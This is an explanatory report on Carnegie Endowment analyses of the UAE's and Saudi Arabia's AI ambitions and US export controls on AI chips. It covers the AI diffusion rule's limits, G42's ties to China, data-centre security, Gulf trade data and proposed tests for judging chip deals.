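# Carnegie Endowment analysis of Gulf AI ambitions and US chip deals

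## Gulf AI plans, US chip controls and the Carnegie authors

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are trying to become centres of artificial intelligence (AI). For that they need large numbers of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The best of these come mostly from the American company Nvidia. The US government controls their export, so it has to decide how many the two Gulf states may have, and on what terms.

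Chip sales would earn money for American firms and tie two rich governments to American technology. They would also give a strategic technology to states that hold joint exercises with China's armed forces and share only some US interests. One fear is diversion, in which exported chips, or the computing power they supply, pass to a barred user such as a Chinese military body. Another is that the Gulf states might become rivals at the leading edge of AI.

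Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, have written about this choice since late 2024. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so each view belongs to the people who signed it. Sam Winter-Levy, a senior fellow in its Technology and International Affairs Program, is the most frequent author. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, formerly a fellow in the same program, had earlier advised the US commerce secretary, whose department issues export licences. Andrew Leber belongs to Carnegie's Middle East Program. The main texts on export policy up to the summer of 2025 are these:

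- 13 December 2024: Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sorts American thinking on AI exports into three strategies.
- 8 May 2025: Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, compare four possible replacements for President Biden's export rule.
- 16 May 2025: Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, offer tests for the agreements that President Trump had just signed.
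- 21 July 2025: Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, propose a strategy for promoting American AI in the Global South.

The first of these draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, some of them in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Elsewhere, the Carnegie researchers used a visit to the UAE, trade and investment data, and a model of data centre costs.

### What the Gulf states want and what they bring

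Both governments expect oil to earn them less in future and want another source of income and influence. Abu Dhabi, the UAE's richest emirate, hopes that foreign and local developers will train and run their largest models there. In May 2025, it and the Trump administration announced a data centre campus with five gigawatts of power capacity. Saudi Arabia began pursuing AI somewhat later than the UAE, as part of Vision 2030, its 2016 plan to move the economy away from oil.

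Neither country can match the United States or China in designing chips or building leading models, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect a shortage of skilled people to hold back many such newcomers. But both states have money and energy. *Special Compute Zones*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, describes Middle Eastern governments courting AI companies with cheap, abundant power and trillion-dollar sovereign wealth funds. Construction can also go quickly because the rulers who control the funds also control land and permits. American AI companies need all of this because they face steep bills for capital, land and electricity, and new power supplies at home are slow to arrive.

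Three organisations recur in the negotiations. G42 is Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Humain is the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. MGX is an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund whose investments include Stargate, the American data centre venture of OpenAI and its partners.

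### Why chips give Washington leverage

American power over the chip trade starts with US export rules, which cover chips made in foreign factories if their design or production relies on American technology. In practice, the most advanced chips do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues any export licence required, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can object or add conditions.

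Winter-Levy judged in December 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and so was unlikely to export many, which left the Gulf without a real second supplier. He also warned that this US advantage might not last. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, so a buyer who breaks the terms of one sale risks losing the next. That threat is limited, because chips already installed may keep working for years after a violation.

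In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that chips would reach China through them. The extension relied on country groups already in the export regulations. The UAE was in group D:4, which concerns missile technology, until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The requirement also applied to Saudi Arabia. Under a separate 2023 provision, a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even if it receives them in the UAE, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

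### Control, promotion and leverage

In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy distinguishes three goals Washington might have for AI exports. It can try to keep the technology (control), sell it widely (diffusion) or trade it for concessions (leverage). By May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had renamed the second strategy "promotion".

Under a strategy of control, the most advanced chips, the largest computing clusters and the weights of leading models would stay within a small club of close allies. Model weights are the numbers that encode a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A typical policy would require licences that officials nearly always refuse. Supporters worry that a host government could steal weights from a data centre on its territory or seize the building. Winter-Levy cites as precedents the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and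 Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Control gives up the sales that promotion would bring, and perhaps the customers too. Saudi Arabia was increasing its joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime while it faced American restrictions, although that alone does not prove that the restrictions were the cause. Control also weakens leverage, because a government that expects a refusal whatever it does has little reason to make concessions.

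The argument for promotion is that American companies should reach customers before Chinese ones do, because customers who have built their services on one supplier's cloud find it expensive to leave. The matching policy would be to drop licence requirements for every country not under a US arms embargo. This would weaken control, because smugglers could go on moving chips to China through third countries and the largest data centres might move to wherever subsidies are most generous. It would also reduce Washington's leverage, because it cannot bargain with chips that anyone may buy.

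A policy of leverage might release chips to the UAE only if Emirati companies removed equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei. Such bargaining hinders promotion by delaying exports. Microsoft, which had invested in G42, complained repeatedly about how long its licences took, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials were citing the wait as evidence of American unreliability. Leverage also conflicts with control, because a successful bargain still sends the chips abroad. And a negotiator can misjudge the chips' value, either giving away a strategic technology for minor concessions or asking so much that the buyer turns to China.

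Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will change the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose June 2024 memo Winter-Levy treats as the clearest case for control, expected decisive breakthroughs within a few years. On that view, even a short American lead justifies losing a lot of business. Supporters of promotion more often compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through economies, and think the countries that use AI most widely will gain most.

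Winter-Levy calls the three groups "crude, stylized" and expects policymakers to mix them. Control and promotion are aims, while leverage is closer to a method. Its results depend on what Washington asks for, so saying that chips give the United States leverage over the Gulf doesn't settle its purpose. If American negotiators demand secure data centres and customer checks, leverage serves control, but if they demand lower tariffs or a vote at the United Nations, it may serve neither control nor promotion.

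### How the AI diffusion rule would have worked for a Gulf buyer

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the Biden administration's last attempt to combine the three aims. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy limited quantities. The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centres were, so an Emirati company could not avoid them by putting its data centre in France.

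Public discussion of the limits uses H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The legal text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), uses "total processing performance" (TPP), a score for computing power that exporters add up across all the chips in an order. The two sets of figures agree. The highest company limit in the rule is 5,064 million TPP, and dividing it by the 320,000 chips in the official summary gives 15,825 TPP per chip. The same divisor turns the other limits into the familiar round numbers:

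| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year, no licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | up to about 100,000 |
| Approved foreign company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved foreign company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

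*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) describes an exemption for small chip orders, which needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. On that description, an Emirati company could start building up a data centre with small orders. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also treat the exemption as open to the whole middle group of countries, but the legal text is less clear for the UAE. The exemption's own paragraph excludes only Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. However, a more general clause lists the exemptions that exporters may use for advanced chips going to group D:4, which includes the UAE, and the small-order exemption is not on the list. Read literally, that would have closed the easiest route for exporting chips to the UAE, though the omission may have been a drafting slip.

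To get more chips, the company or its supplier would apply for a licence. BIS would normally approve applications until licensed shipments to the UAE since the start of 2025 reached about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and would refuse them after that. If the UAE gave Washington assurances on matters such as export controls and technology security, the cap could as much as double, though the rule did not guarantee this.

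A larger buyer needed approval as a "National Validated End User". It had to show that it had no ties to Chinese military bodies and did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. It also had to protect its data centres to the standard the US government requires for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and report its chips and customers twice a year. Its government needed an arrangement with Washington. In return, the buyer's allowance would grow each quarter, from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose this schedule to keep such companies about twelve months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

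According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these allowances came on top of the national cap. Each applied to one company in one country, so two separately approved companies could together have held 640,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by 2027. The cap of 50,000 per country therefore did not limit total computing power in the Gulf.

The last route allowed trusted cloud companies from the United States and its close allies to each place up to 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25 percent outside the allied group. American firms had to keep at least half in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that 7 percent would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027 for the largest of these companies. They conclude that many hundreds of thousands of chips, divided among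 several companies, could have gone to the Gulf under Biden's rule.

Without further permission, approved companies could not train the most advanced closed models in the Gulf. These were initially defined as models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train and whose weights the developer kept private. An approved Emirati company could not store the weights of such models either, but an American company could store them in the UAE if its facility met the security standards. Running models for customers remained legal. The administration was willing to accept a large AI industry in the Gulf as long as the leading models and the firms that held them stayed American or allied.

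The rule never operated as designed. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it, but gave no timetable. In July 2026, the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, as the Federal Register shows, but BIS was enforcing it only for certain country groups and for companies with owners from China or other embargoed countries.

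The Gulf states gained less from this than most of the middle group. The caps and the path to approved status were gone, but the 2023 licence requirement remained, so each large order again needed Washington's approval, with no published limit on how much it would approve. Trump was in the Gulf that week, and his administration was already signing agreements to supply the chips.

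## Interviews, a site visit and trade data on the UAE's ties to China

Whether those agreements were wise depended partly on how far the UAE, and G42 in particular, had separated itself from China. A delegation of American technology and security scholars had visited the UAE in October 2024 to find out. Four of them published their conclusions in January in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025). Winter-Levy wrote it with Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that hosts the report, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND.

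The delegation held private interviews with senior Emirati officials and with executives of Microsoft and G42, spoke to American and allied officials, and toured a 21-megawatt data centre. CSIS arranged some of the meetings through its own contacts. The Emirati embassy in Washington proposed others, which the delegation could refuse. According to CSIS's funding note for the report, the UAE government paid travel and accommodation costs for some delegates, but not for those from RAND. It did not fund the research or writing and had no say in the text. CSIS has received other Emirati money, according to *Deep diplomacy* (Gamie, 2026), an article hostile to the UAE that cites Quincy Institute data on think-tank funding.

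The embassy that sponsored the 2024 delegation's visit also sponsored a similar trip in December 2025. One participant in the later trip, a supporter of chip controls on China, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) that they had no illusions about why they had been invited. Most of the people the 2024 delegation met in the UAE wanted Washington to approve more chips, so their professions of loyalty to the United States are weak evidence. Remarks that hurt the speaker's own case are stronger evidence, and the interviews produced several.

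### What Microsoft and G42 gave each other

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) announced that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that the two companies would support a $1 billion fund for developers. The deal gave G42 a powerful American partner and a better chance of obtaining Nvidia chips, while Microsoft gained a large customer. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* pointed out that much of Microsoft's investment would come back as Azure fees.

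G42 executives told the delegation that they had originally wanted a partnership with Microsoft but not its investment. Microsoft executives said that G42's plan for a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya had persuaded them to invest, because they hoped to supply developing countries before Chinese companies could.

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, helped broker Microsoft's investment in G42, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The Biden administration had held up the investment until it won this and other concessions, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In Winter-Levy's terms, the administration was using its leverage. Two months after the deal was announced, White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed it as an alternative to Huawei, Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked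 Microsoft’s investment in UAE AI champion G42*.

Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement on security and compliance, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. The deal also reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. The surveillance ban matters because G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that had spied on journalists and dissidents. But Microsoft, which earns money from G42, is responsible for enforcing the ban.

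G42 and its data centre company, Khazna, were building three new data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. Allen and colleagues put the total at nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, although their estimates for the individual sites add up to only 80,000 to 90,000. Either total is well above the roughly 50,000 that the AI diffusion rule would have allowed the whole UAE under ordinary licences. Microsoft, however, could have used the rule's separate route for trusted American cloud companies. It planned to use the centres for inference, which means running trained models for customers.

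### G42's plans beyond Microsoft

G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times the three centres' 160 megawatts, or 1.6 to 16 gigawatts, with or without Microsoft. Executives spoke of hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2026 and several gigawatts by the end of 2027, some of it abroad. They thought about five gigawatts was possible inside the UAE but gave no date. Seven months after the visit, Abu Dhabi and the Trump administration announced a five-gigawatt campus, matching the executives' estimate.

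They are a weaker guide to what the Emiratis can deliver. The consultancy PwC, whose figures the report uses, expected the UAE to have 5.4 gigawatts of spare electricity in 2030, and a five-gigawatt campus running at full power would take nearly all of it. The evidence that construction is cheap is also weak. Khazna's 100-megawatt centre will reportedly cost $272 million, which Allen and colleagues calculate is just over a quarter of the global average. Yet Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of its new centres. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $800 million to $1.2 billion, roughly the American price.

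### The evidence that G42 broke with China

G42 owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and ran its data centres partly on Huawei equipment. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both sides and had to choose, Fortune (2023) reported. A G42 representative told the delegation that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance and in two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, and had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched the removal of Huawei equipment.

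One G42 representative admitted that a good part of that hardware had already lost much of its value. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. According to Gamie's account of the investigation, G42 said in a presentation that it had removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, less than a tenth of the figure the delegation heard. Both figures come from G42, and both could be right if the larger one includes other Chinese suppliers or counts the original purchase prices.

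According to the summary of the same investigation in Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided*, American officials gave Sheikh Tahnoon a list of demands in June 2023, including an independent audit of G42, and he agreed to them. When American intelligence later found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. So the pressure worked, but some of Xiao's assurances had been wrong, and a company that receives such hints may fix only what the Americans have already noticed.

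The sale of the Chinese shares is less convincing than the removal of hardware. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. Allen and colleagues think this looks more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, treats the transfer as a sign that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing, but it cites the same Bloomberg story and adds no independent evidence. Allen and colleagues also mention a Lunate fund with large holdings in Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, but the fund tracks a share index, so its holdings are weak evidence of a strategic tie.

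The authors were also puzzled that Beijing, which has retaliated against other countries for removing Chinese equipment, made no public complaint about G42. They raise the possibility of a quiet agreement, but their interviews suggest that China was trying to win the Emiratis back. An Emirati foreign ministry official described heavy Chinese pressure to move away from the United States, and Huawei was a top sponsor of the UAE's main technology fair that October.

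Even if G42's break was complete, other parts of the UAE kept working with China. The state-owned telecoms company e& was building network services with both Huawei and Microsoft, and in February 2024 it signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered its data centres. e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's AI centres. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, which may have given China information about Western combat aircraft.

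Emirati officials were open about the limits of the change. One told the delegation that decoupling was right for sensitive technology, in an "isolated part of our economy". Another called a complete break "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. Allen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand one, since the United States itself trades heavily with China. They ask instead whether the UAE can keep a credible boundary around strategic technology.

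A more serious allegation about G42 came out nine months after their report. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped to extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, and it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. FDD calls the report unconfirmed but still wants the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The alleged transfer came before G42 sold its Chinese holdings, so it can't show that the company's later break with China was false. If it happened, though, militarily useful technology left through an ordinary business relationship, and guarding imported chips would not have stopped it.

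### Security at the data centre

The tour included a 21-megawatt centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 said that it met the conditions of its American export licences and had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also described strict identity checks on customers, especially those training leading AI models.

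Allen and colleagues found these claims plausible. The measures looked like normal American commercial practice, and nothing on the visit contradicted the claims. But they could not fully verify them, and a tour is a poor way to do so because visitors can't see who is using the building's chips over the internet.

They worried more that normal commercial security practice might be too weak, because it deals mostly with privacy and cybercrime, while a data centre holding valuable model weights could face an attack by a state such as China. They cite a RAND analysis which found that protecting weights would take far better security than AI companies and cloud providers currently had, in the United States as well as the UAE. Keeping barred customers from using the chips remotely also requires identifying customers and monitoring how they use the computing power.

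One G42 executive complained that the company was already losing customers to less strict competitors because of compliance. This complaint supports the claim that the controls were real. But losing customers also gives G42 a reason to relax the controls if Washington stops checking, unless its competitors have to meet the same standard, as the executive asked.

### Technological lock-in and the case for caution

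Microsoft officials claimed they could lock the UAE into American technology if Washington approved their chip exports. They counted on the cost of leaving Azure, and on Microsoft's AI applications becoming harder to leave as more people used them, as happened with Word and Excel.

Allen and colleagues were sceptical because large AI companies employ engineers who can move systems from one platform to another. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already used several cloud providers. G42 was also preparing to switch between platforms more easily. It was the largest customer of the American chip start-up Cerebras, had begun working with Qualcomm, and wanted software that would let its customers ignore which chips they were using.

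This weakens Microsoft's argument, but it doesn't make switching to Huawei easy for the UAE, since Cerebras and Qualcomm chips also fall under American export controls. China's inability to make enough advanced chips may have done more than any dependence on Azure to keep the UAE tied to American technology. Emirati officials repeatedly said they were willing to give up Chinese AI because they believed American technology was ahead, so that commitment could weaken if the American lead shrank.

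The authors recommended that Washington support the Microsoft-led projects and be cautious about the UAE's wider plans. The Microsoft clusters were fairly small, an American company would operate them, and they might draw the UAE closer to American technology. Several gigawatts under G42's own control would call for more caution. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, had said publicly that the country would use American technology while building AI platforms that it owned and controlled. Emirati business people told the delegation that local models still performed poorly compared with American ones. But with more chips and foreign talent, an undemocratic government with close ties to China might become a serious competitor.

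In practice the two sets of plans are hard to separate, because G42 and Khazna also build the Microsoft centres and gain experience from them. The report also recommended that Washington state what it wanted. One Emirati official said the government hesitated to distance itself further from China because nobody had explained what would earn the country a better export classification.

### Leber's trade data

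In *Imports and Influence*, Leber (2025) examined the same question using trade data for the six Arab Gulf monarchies. Their imports from China have nearly tripled since 2008, while those from the United States stopped growing around 2012. Chinese cars rose from almost nothing to nearly 14 percent of the region's car imports by value in about a decade. From 2018 to 2023, the main years of 5G construction, China supplied almost 80 percent of the region's imported mobile-phone base stations.

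The exception is weapons, which the Gulf states still buy mainly from the United States and Europe, turning to China chiefly when Washington refuses a sale. Leber concludes that they depend on America for security and want China for trade, and that AI deals are unlikely to change either. The UAE's choices fit this pattern. It eventually gave up trying to buy American F-35 fighters rather than satisfy Washington's concerns about its links with China. Soon after Trump's visit in May 2025, an Emirati minister led a large delegation to China to promote economic cooperation.

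In November 2025, as Washington approved chip sales to G42 and Humain, Leber went further in *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?*, arguing that no quantity of American chips would persuade the Gulf states to decouple from China. Leber was disputing a claim by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that chip sales would box China out of the Middle East. Leber pointed out that even the Gulf's technology sector relies on Chinese goods. The UAE's semiconductor imports averaged over $730 million a year from 2020 to 2023, with more than two-thirds coming from Chinese firms. It also imported nearly $1 billion of higher-end graphics chips in 2023, over half of that by value from Chinese firms.

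The graphics-chip figure can't establish that China was already a major supplier of AI hardware, because customs records generally show where a product was made or shipped from, not who designed its main component. A graphics card assembled in China around an American chip can therefore count as a Chinese import. The base-station figures are limited as a precedent for AI because no American company was a leading maker of that equipment, while the United States has the strongest supplier of advanced AI chips.

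The figures suggest that a sudden turn away from China is very unlikely, since replacing so many goods would be slow and costly. But the detailed figures end in 2023 or 2024, before the big deals, so they can't show what the Gulf states would do in return for a large supply of AI chips. G42's removal of Huawei equipment suggests that the US can use chips to win a narrower concession from a single company. Leber doubts that American leverage extends much further, and recommends judging each deal on whether the technology and data will be safe from misuse and whether data centres in the Gulf create new dangers for the United States.

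## Policy analysis: how to judge a chip deal

Leber's advice to judge each deal separately leaves open which terms matter most. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had addressed that question in May 2025, in three texts published around the time of Trump's Gulf tour. The texts covered global export rules, the case against moving AI to the Gulf, and the signs of a good or bad deal.

### Four replacements for the diffusion rule

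When Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote on 8 May, the Trump administration seemed likely to repeal the diffusion rule but had not chosen a replacement. They compared four possible replacements.

The strictest option, an American monopoly, would extend the strategy of control to close allies. The two authors expected this to hurt American AI companies, which need the electricity available in countries such as Canada, Australia and Norway. Allies might also retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands help keep chip-making machines out of China, and if they stopped, Chinese chip makers could catch up quickly.

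Repeal without replacement could mean either full promotion, with no restrictions outside the arms-embargoed countries, or a return to the 2024 rules, under which the Gulf states would still need licences. The authors called the second option "far from the worst outcome", but officials would then need a policy for deciding on Gulf applications.

Under bilateral bargaining, every country would need licences by default and could earn easier terms through concessions. Washington might make bad bargains, such as trading chips for larger purchases of American soybeans, or it might reach very few deals. The Biden administration spent months on Microsoft's deal with G42 and never reached a wider agreement with the UAE. A dispute among the four departments that review licences can in theory reach the president. With thousands of applications and no general policy, exports could stop even if no one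 had decided to stop them.

The authors preferred to keep three groups of countries and correct what they saw as Biden's mistakes. Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union would join the allies that could buy freely, and other governments would have a clearer way to earn the same status. India would get a higher cap. The exemption for small orders would fall from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year to about 300, because a buyer could use several shell companies to build up a large stock without a licence. The new limit would then double each year for three years to allow for faster chips, reaching 2,400, which is above the original limit.

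One of their proposed changes would have loosened the rules for the Gulf by dropping the 7 percent limit on what a trusted American cloud company could place in any one middle-group country. Such a company could then in principle have put its whole middle-group allowance of 25 percent in the UAE.

Trump's policy was repeal for most countries and direct bargaining with the two Gulf governments. The worldwide licensing backlog never formed, because most buyers no longer needed a licence. But the first approvals for G42 and Humain under the May agreements still took six months, although the president supported the deals. That fits the paper's warning about slow bargaining. Whether Washington also made a bad bargain depends on the terms.

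### The case against offshoring AI

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in the Foreign Policy article *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the chips were worth more than the Gulf was offering. American companies could not get enough of them, so any that went to Gulf companies would leave fewer for American ones. The article compared such a sale to Russia's sale of Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million, decades before anyone struck oil there. The comparison only partly works because AI chips, unlike territory, wear out or fall behind within a few years, although the industry that grows up around them could last much longer.

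They also doubted that the buyers were reliable. China is Saudi Arabia's top trading partner and the largest buyer of its oil, and the kingdom needs Russia's help to keep oil prices high. Both Gulf states have spied on American citizens. Better AI in the region might also erode Israel's military advantage, which Washington has long promised to preserve.

Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf has the energy AI needs. In January 2026, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the Emirati campus could take some of the energy burden off the United States (The National, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already argued that permits were much of the problem in the United States, and that Norway, Canada and other close allies had power to spare. Those allies are safer hosts, but they may not match the Gulf's combination of power, capital and fast construction.

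Putting American companies in charge of the data centres would not fully answer the article's objection, because if one developer takes advantage of cheap Gulf energy and money, its competitors will feel pressure to follow. This concern is hard to reconcile with the article's proposal to drop the 7 percent limit and let cloud companies choose their locations. The two positions are consistent only if another rule keeps the largest training clusters in the United States, which the article also proposed. American companies would have been allowed to build some data centres with partners such as G42, but not to move their largest operations. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

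### Would refusal leave the market to China?

Sacks thought selling too little was the greater danger. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that American companies were "no longer the only game in town" and that the country that gathered partners fastest would win. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the Gulf to supply AI to emerging markets across Asia and Africa. Soliman (2025) warned that China will quickly fill the vacuum if Washington turns the UAE and Saudi Arabia away out of suspicion.

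Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy answered that China had too few advanced chips to export them at scale, a point Winter-Levy had also made in 2024. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* adds that any chip China sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own developers. However, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* treated Huawei's role as an open question.

This answer is strong for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips but weaker for the rest of the market. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were already operating in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report. They can compete for ordinary cloud customers without supplying a giant AI campus.

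The evidence of a shortage also dates from 2025, so applying the same argument in late 2026 would require current figures for Chinese production. The argument would fail if Huawei could fill a large Gulf order without leaving Chinese developers short. Humain's public vow not to buy Huawei equipment doesn't settle the matter, because the company had an obvious reason to make it while seeking American chips.

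Both sides worried that the American lead would shrink. Sacks concluded that Washington should sell chips while it was ahead, but the Carnegie authors thought it should bargain hard while it still could. Soliman doesn't claim that chip sales will lead to a break with China. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the UAE could deepen its technology partnership with the United States and still keep its Chinese trade. Leber's view of the facts is close to this.

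### What the two governments announced in May 2025

G42 would build the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies would help operate it, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Later in May, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster with Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 would also build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

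The official statements did not say how many chips the UAE could buy. Unnamed sources told Hawkins and colleagues that a draft would allow 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies in the UAE. The terms could still change.

### How many chips

On 16 May, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed judging chip deals by the number of chips, the recipients, the security measures and the concessions Washington gets in return.

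The Carnegie analysis considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years manageable. That many could still serve worrying purposes. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000 advanced chips. But the analysis judged it impractical to block such quantities when buyers can rent similar computing power remotely. A deal that let Saudi or Emirati companies gather more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put them on course to match the scale of the leading AI developers' data centres. If one company acquired more than a million by 2027, it could have enough for the world's largest training cluster.

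These thresholds combine measurement with judgement. The largest AI data centre at the time, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. The 400,000 figure is twice that, and somewhat above the 320,000 that Biden's rule would have allowed an approved foreign company in 2027. But it does not come from a calculation of harm, and "manageable" is the Carnegie analysis's judgement of an acceptable risk.

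The one-million threshold depends on a forecast about competitors. xAI planned to install up to a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips at its site. The Carnegie analysis counts each GB200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the site could have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. G42 would have the largest cluster only if it built faster than xAI. Just Security cites an unnamed member of the US administration who suggested that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE.

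To compare the Gulf orders with the thresholds, the table assumes that every chip in these plans equals 2.5 H100s, the same rate as for the GB200. This may be too low for newer models such as the GB300. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain's first 18,000 chips would be GB300s. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

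| Order or plan | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's first phase | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| November 2025 licence, each company | up to 35,000 | up to 87,500 |
| Amazon's planned data centre with Humain in Riyadh | up to 150,000 | up to 375,000 |
| G42's share of the draft UAE deal, 2025 to 2027 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| Humain's three-year plan, Saudi Arabia and the US | up to 600,000 | up to 1.5 million |
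| Whole draft UAE deal, 2025 to 2027 | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |

Each November licence therefore falls within the range the authors considered manageable. Nvidia also uses the GB300 name for a module with two processors. If the Commerce Department counted modules, each licence would cover 175,000 H100-equivalents, which is still far below 400,000.

The larger plans would fail the test. G42's share of the draft deal would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years. Hawkins and colleagues' sources put the total over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million, more than the 750,000 in the table. Faster chips in later years or a longer deal could explain the difference. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the deal might last until 2030. Six years at 100,000 chips a year would give 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

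Humain's total is harder to judge because HUMAIN (2025) did not say how many of the 600,000 chips would go to Saudi Arabia. The Riyadh data centre alone could come close to the 400,000 threshold, but Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025) refers only to "AI accelerators", some of which may be less powerful than a GB300.

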